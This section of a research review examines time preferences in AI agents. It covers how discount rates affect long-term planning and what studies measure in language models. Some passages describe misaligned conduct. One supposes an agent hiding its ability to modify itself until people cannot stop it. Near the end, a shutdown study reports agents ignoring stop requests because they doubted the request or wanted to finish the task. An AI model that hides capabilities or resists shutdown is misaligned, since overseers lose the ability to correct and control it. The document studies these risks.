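Designers could also make an agent short-sighted by putting a date in its goals. The forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?* describes an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, whose utility falls to zero forever after a certain time. If a deception would benefit the oracle only after that time, the oracle has no reason to attempt it, and might reveal the scheme if doing so gained it utility sooner. A fixed date also avoids the reversals that a sliding horizon causes. But the oracle would need a clock that it can't alter, and the post suggests one based on radioactive decay. The oracle would also be indifferent to any harm its answers caused after the deadline.

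### Would an agent change its own discount factor?

An impatient agent with a constant γ has no reason of its own to become patient. Suppose an agent with a γ of 0.9 could raise it to 0.99 from the next step on. At that step, it would then give up one unit of reward for three units 50 steps later. At its current γ, the agent values the lost unit at 0.9 and the three later units at about 0.014, so it judges the change to be worse than staying as it is. A patient agent has the same kind of reason not to become impatient.

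However, an agent may benefit from changing its own preferences when other agents respond to the change. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, mention Omohundro's point that an agent open to blackmail might benefit from visibly acquiring a dislike of giving in. Similarly, a customer might pay an impatient agent in advance for a long project, on condition that it first becomes patient enough to finish the work. The agent would accept to get the immediate payment.

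An impatient agent would also do little to stop others from making it more patient in the distant future, even though it has no reason to abandon its impatience itself. If its γ is 0.9 and it earns 1 per step, everything it expects to earn from step 100 onward is now worth less than 0.0003, so it would give up almost nothing to prevent developers from raising its γ at that point.

An agent whose preferences reverse over time, however, has a reason to bind its future self if it foresees the reversal. Miller and Yampolskiy describe a hyperbolic discounter that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). On Monday it prefers a reward of 30 on Wednesday to one of 16 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday it will take the 16.

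One solution is to change the weight to 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two payments are worth 8 and 10, as they were on Monday, and the agent waits. Each date keeps the weight it had on Monday. The agent is still not an exponential discounter, because it becomes more patient as time passes. A thousand days after the change, a reward has to be 1,001 days away to have half the weight of an immediate one, compared with one day at the start.

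Self-binding doesn't always increase patience, though. An agent that binds itself makes its later selves keep the weight it now gives to each future date. Whether this makes them more or less patient depends on the shape of its discount function. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the next ten steps and none to anything later. If it binds itself, its later selves will still care only about those ten steps, so they will look less and less far ahead, and after the tenth step they will care about nothing.

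Miller and Yampolskiy think that a utility function that emerged unpredictably would almost certainly produce such reversals, because most discount functions do. Their argument has the same weakness as counting goals in the power-seeking theorems, since training doesn't pick discount functions at random.

An agent whose preferences reverse over time may still not rewrite them. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that its creators might have blocked such changes, or that it might dislike making them. It might also wait, hiding its ability to modify itself until people could no longer stop it. In a race to capture distant resources, it might not want to spend the few nanoseconds the change would take. Time dilation, which makes clocks run at different rates depending on speed and gravity, could also make it hard to tie discount weights to a date. The agent could instead leave its preferences alone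 and restrict its future self in other ways, such as by reducing that self's intelligence or distorting its information. Preferences that reverse may therefore cause trouble for people even if they never lead to patience.

### Does long-term thinking come with intelligence?

The forum post *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* discusses whether agents that become more intelligent also tend to become more rational, in the sense of choosing actions for their consequences. Omohundro argued in 2008 that they do, but according to the post, his argument seems to assume an AI that is already fairly rational.

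Defenders of the idea argue that many flaws don't survive reflection. An agent programmed to be certain that 51 is a prime number would see no need to build that certainty into a successor, because it would expect any intelligent system to work out the facts. Preferences may disappear in the same way. An agent that makes paperclips but has an arbitrary horror of one string of characters might build a successor without the horror, because others could use it to make threats.

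Critics reply that these examples start with agents that are almost entirely rational. They see no general force that pushes other systems the same way, and point out that Google Maps plans routes well without turning into an agent with goals in the world. Some still expect goal-directed AI, because people will build systems to achieve their own goals.

Neither of the defenders' examples applies to a constant discount factor. A low γ isn't a belief that a successor could discover to be false, and it doesn't invite threats. It does let patient agents acquire the impatient agent's future resources for little in return now, but on terms that suit both. One participant in the debate judged an agent with a horizon of a hundred-millionth of a second to be rational but strange, and an agent whose goals always covered the next five seconds to be less rational, because its plans would keep changing.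 Reflection gives an agent a reason to remove a moving window like this, but not to lengthen a short horizon.

In a separate forum debate, people disagree about whether anyone could build a highly intelligent system that doesn't care about the long term. One side argues that the thinking an agent needs to get things done in the next minute also works for the next century. They say nobody knows how to separate this kind of thinking from caring about the results, so most programs that reason well about the distant future will probably also have goals for it. The other side cites the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They argue that a machine that always prefers one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute could fully understand the next century without caring about it.

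The second side is right that such a machine is possible, and the first side doesn't deny it. The two sides disagree about what training for competence is likely to produce. MONA offers a little evidence that models can be trained for competence without becoming patient. In its programming experiment, models tried the two-step trick under both kinds of training, but only ordinary training taught them to rely on it.

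## What time preferences have been measured in language models?

If growing capability pushes AI systems toward the axioms of the impatience theorems, language models should discount the future at a constant positive rate, and more capable models should show this pattern more clearly. Researchers can test this prediction with the questions that economists and psychologists use to measure impatience in people, and several groups have now asked language models these questions.

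### From choices to a discount curve

In most of these studies, the subject chooses between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, and researchers vary the amounts until the choice switches. Someone who is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,600 in a year gives money a year away a weight of 1,000/1,600, or 0.625. Repeating this for many delays produces a discount curve.

The researcher then looks for a formula that fits the curve. An exponential discounter who wants $1,600 after one year wants 1.6 times as much for each further year, or about $10,500 after five. A hyperbolic discounter, whose weight at delay t is 1/(1+kt), wants only $4,000 after five years if they also want $1,600 after one. The researcher can therefore use the long delays to tell which formula fits better. A common measure of fit is the average gap between the measured weights and the formula's.

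A quicker method is to assume the hyperbolic formula and estimate only k, which is lower for more patient subjects. Psychologists do this with the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 fixed choices. One choice is between $31 today and $85 in a week, and anyone who takes the $31 must have a k above (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25 per day. The estimate is the k that best fits all 27 answers.

Other tests check directly for preference reversals. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asks models to choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. A model that chooses the $110 here but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow violates stationarity.

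### Larger models fit the hyperbolic curve better

The main evidence on how discounting changes with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices to find the amount at which the model was equally likely to take the $1,000 now or wait.

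A hyperbola fit the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential curve fit them poorly. Across models, higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, were associated with a better hyperbolic fit and a worse exponential fit.

The argument predicts the opposite. The result is more striking because the larger models in the same study were more coherent in other ways. The chance that their preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, and their valuations of lotteries came closer to expected utility. As models got larger, their preferences came closer to satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but moved further from a constant discount rate. If there is a general pressure toward coherence, it doesn't seem to extend to stationarity.

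An agent can avoid preference reversals by tying its discount weights to calendar dates. This is harder for a language model that gets each question in a new conversation, with no record of its earlier answers. It will give the same answers next month as it does today, so its preferences will reverse and a trader could exploit them.

The trend has two weaknesses as evidence about coherence. Mazeika and colleagues' main analysis excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so the trend covers only models that already had an orderly time preference. The larger models may also just be better at imitating people, who tend to discount hyperbolically too.

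The hyperbolic shape alone doesn't show that these models place considerable weight on the future, although Mazeika and colleagues draw that conclusion from it. A hyperbola that matches an exponential curve at short delays falls more slowly at long ones, but it can still be steep. With a k of 1 per month, money five years away keeps only 1/61 of its value.

### Patient on one test, impatient on another

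The most detailed results on the discount rate itself come from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* by Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026). They gave the Kirby questionnaire to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and to one Claude and one Gemini model. Estimates of the discount rate k ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0025 per day, five to eight times lower than the 0.013 of a human comparison group. Three of the four models scored exactly 0.0016, probably because the questionnaire's 27 fixed questions can distinguish only a limited number of rates.

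With the two Qwen models, they then varied the later payment in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, and searched for the amount at which the model switched. Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions, but Qwen3-8B had one on only 8. The table shows what the different estimates of k imply if the hyperbolic formula holds for a full year.

| Who and how | k per day | Delay that halves the value | Value today of $100 in a year |
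|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, questionnaire | 0.0016 | 625 days | $63 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | 400 days | $52 |
| People, questionnaire | 0.013 | 77 days | $17 |
| Qwen3-4B, search for switching points (median) | 0.018 | 56 days | $13 |
| Qwen3-8B, search for switching points (median) | 0.057 | 18 days | $5 |

Qwen3-8B therefore looks much more patient than people on one test and much less patient on the other, although both tests used the same immediate payments and delays. It is hard to say that such a model has a discount rate.

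Asking the models to write out their reasoning reduced the number of questions with switching points from 26 to 10 for Qwen3-4B and raised it from 8 to 12 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-4B had fewer because it kept choosing immediate payment. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week and gave inflation as a reason.

The difference was greater when the researchers told the models to answer as a heroin user. Heroin users in the human data had a k of 0.025, about twice that of the comparison group. The smaller model became more impatient in that role. The larger one, when it reasoned first, chose to wait on 22 of the original 27 questions and wrote about recovery and self-control. In one case it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately.

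The written reasoning didn't always match the answer either. Playing the same role, Qwen3-4B argued for taking $47 today both when the alternative was $924 in 160 days and when it was $925. It took the $47 over the $924 but chose to wait for the $925. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared only two models from one family, so their results don't show how reasoning affects discounting in larger systems.

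### Can models respect a deadline?

The same researchers tested whether 30 models can take time into account at all. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so a coherent agent should take it.

Only leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, did so 95–100% of the time. Qwen3-4B did so only 24% of the time. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored about 50% because it nearly always decided by the order of the options. With a two-year deadline, it changed its answer every time the researchers swapped them.

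Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models passed by following a crude rule of taking the $20,000 whenever the deadline was under ten years. But a model that worked out which payment would arrive in time would make the same choices, because the larger payment arrives at exactly ten years. The smaller Claude models' answers at deadlines of 20 and 50 years are better evidence for a crude rule, because the order of the options swayed them. Claude Opus 4.7 still took the larger sum at least 97% of the time.

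This part of the test measures competence with time, not patience. On the prompts without a deadline, which are better evidence of patience, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 88% of the time. Choosing $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months implies a discount rate below about 18% a year, if each additional dollar is worth the same to the agent. GPT-5.4 made that choice 62.5% of the time, and always waited when the larger sum was $300,000 or more.

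Those answers fit the questionnaire quite well. An agent with a k of 0.0016 per day would value the $20,000 at about $15,500 today and the $100,000 at about $14,600, so it would be nearly indifferent between them but would clearly wait for $300,000. Other models had no stable preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first.

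The researchers also changed a model's time preference by steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity as it runs. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the only model they steered, this made the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4 times as high. Reversing the pattern pushed the model toward the short term, and stronger steering in either direction made its writing worse. If the method works in larger models, developers could choose a model's time preference whether or not its other preferences are coherent.

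### Many models show no orderly discounting

Disorderly answers are common in other studies too. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on a list of eight choices between a few cents sooner and 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to name the first choice in which it would wait. The researchers converted the answers to discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, and compared the results after telling the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented.

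Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, shifted strongly in the right direction. Both were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They also became more patient when asked to act as a finance minister and less patient in a disaster scenario. GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave scattered answers to the same question, and GPT-4o even discounted more when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer every time.

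The scale in this study could not have detected a very patient model. An agent indifferent between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks has a discount factor of 0.95 for that period, which compounds to about 0.51 over a year. If a one-sentence instruction can move a model from one end of the scale to the other, the result is better evidence of how well the model follows instructions than of a preference of its own.

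*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used a more basic standard, which is that any discounter, exponential or hyperbolic, should want more extra money for a longer delay. The study offered small models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families a choice between two payments, with the later one up to 180 days away, and estimated how the chance of choosing the later payment depended on the delay and the extra money.

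Most of the models, including several that reasoned before answering, did not follow this pattern. Qwen3-4B required less extra money for longer waits. Qwen3-8B followed the pattern most clearly, although its rate changed when the researchers turned its reasoning on or off.

Reasoning made these models more consistent on tests of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. So Tak and colleagues, like Mazeika and colleagues, found that models could come closer to the axioms of expected utility without acquiring a constant discount rate. This counts against inferring the impatience axioms from general coherence, though the models were too small for us to learn much about the most capable systems.

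### Is the rate positive?

The theorems also require a discount factor below 1. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compares seven language models with people in 53 countries, using a formula that gives a payment t periods away the weight βδᵗ. δ is an ordinary discount factor, and a β below 1 reduces the weight of all delayed payments. The models clustered at the patient end on both β and δ. Four of them, including o3-mini and GPT-4.1, had a δ above 1, so they gave later money more weight than earlier money.

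*Artificial Finance* takes this as a sign of faulty reasoning. The axioms for finite lives showed that a discount factor above 1 isn't contradictory over a finite period. But it is strange when applied to money, because anyone who wants $100 next year can take it now and keep it. These answers are probably mistakes, and they are stronger evidence against a stable positive discount rate than for a preference for the future.

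Results from two generations of Claude models fit the prediction better. *EconEvals* (2025) repeatedly offers models $100 now or a larger sum after a delay of one month to five years. It finds the annual interest rate, from 0% to 20%, that best explains a model's choices, and scores how closely the choices follow that rate. It also checks that models can apply an interest rate given in the prompt. With a delay of one year, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's choices were more consistent than those of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also implied a lower interest rate, which means the newer model was more patient.

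### Why choices about money may not predict conduct

Even a consistent answer about money may be weak evidence of what an agent cares about. The theorems concern the value an agent gives to outcomes, and money isn't an outcome of that kind. An agent, like a human investor, may prefer early payment only because the money can earn a return in the meantime. A language model also doesn't receive or spend the money. Under the *EconEvals* prompt, the model is choosing for a user, so its answer may be an estimate of what would suit that person.

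Financial advice raises the same difficulty. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) fits preferences to a language model's lifetime saving recommendations and finds unusually high patience. But the model relied on simple rules. When a simulated worker lost their job and about half their income, it recommended cutting spending by a similar share, whereas in the standard economic model the worker would live off savings and hardly cut spending. A rule such as "always save part of your income" could make the advice look patient even if the language model did not weigh the present against the future.

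The studies also measure discounting in days or months, while an AI agent's work consists of steps that may take seconds. If the measured rates applied to an agent's work, they would hardly matter within a working day. At a k of 0.0016 per day, a reward eight hours away loses about 0.05% of its value, and at 0.057, the highest median in the table, it loses about 2%. An agent could also discount steeply with each step it takes and still give patient answers to questions about dollars and years, because its training on long tasks may have little effect on how it answers a questionnaire.

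Fewer studies measure how models behave. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models chose the option they had rated highest in just over 60% of open-ended questions, so their stated preferences had some connection to their behavior. But the models still gave only a single reply to each question.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates a discount factor from models' moves in games that last several rounds, such as one where players share a resource they can use up. It also estimates the chance that a model considers only the current round, which helps to separate impatience from a failure to plan.

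Abels and colleagues measured models' preferences with standard questionnaires, but the results did not consistently predict how the models played games. Estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others. This is only indirect evidence about time preference, because the questionnaires covered fairness, other players' payoffs and the environment, but there is no obvious reason why answers about money and delay would predict behavior better. Abels and colleagues also cite work by Cook and colleagues, who estimated discounting from how models search for a job, where accepting an offer means giving up the chance of a better one later.

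*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. The model decides minute by minute whether to keep waiting, alongside other agents. This is closer to what patience requires of an agent, because the model can give in at any point, but a wait of minutes is still very short compared with the plans that worry safety researchers.

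Shutdown tests measure whether agents stop when asked to partway through a task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted verifiable requests to stop into recorded coding and computer tasks. Across seven models, agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, and the highest rate for one model on one set was 11.7%. Some of the agents that didn't comply doubted that the request was genuine. Others explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, and neither of these motives requires an agent to look beyond the end of its current task.
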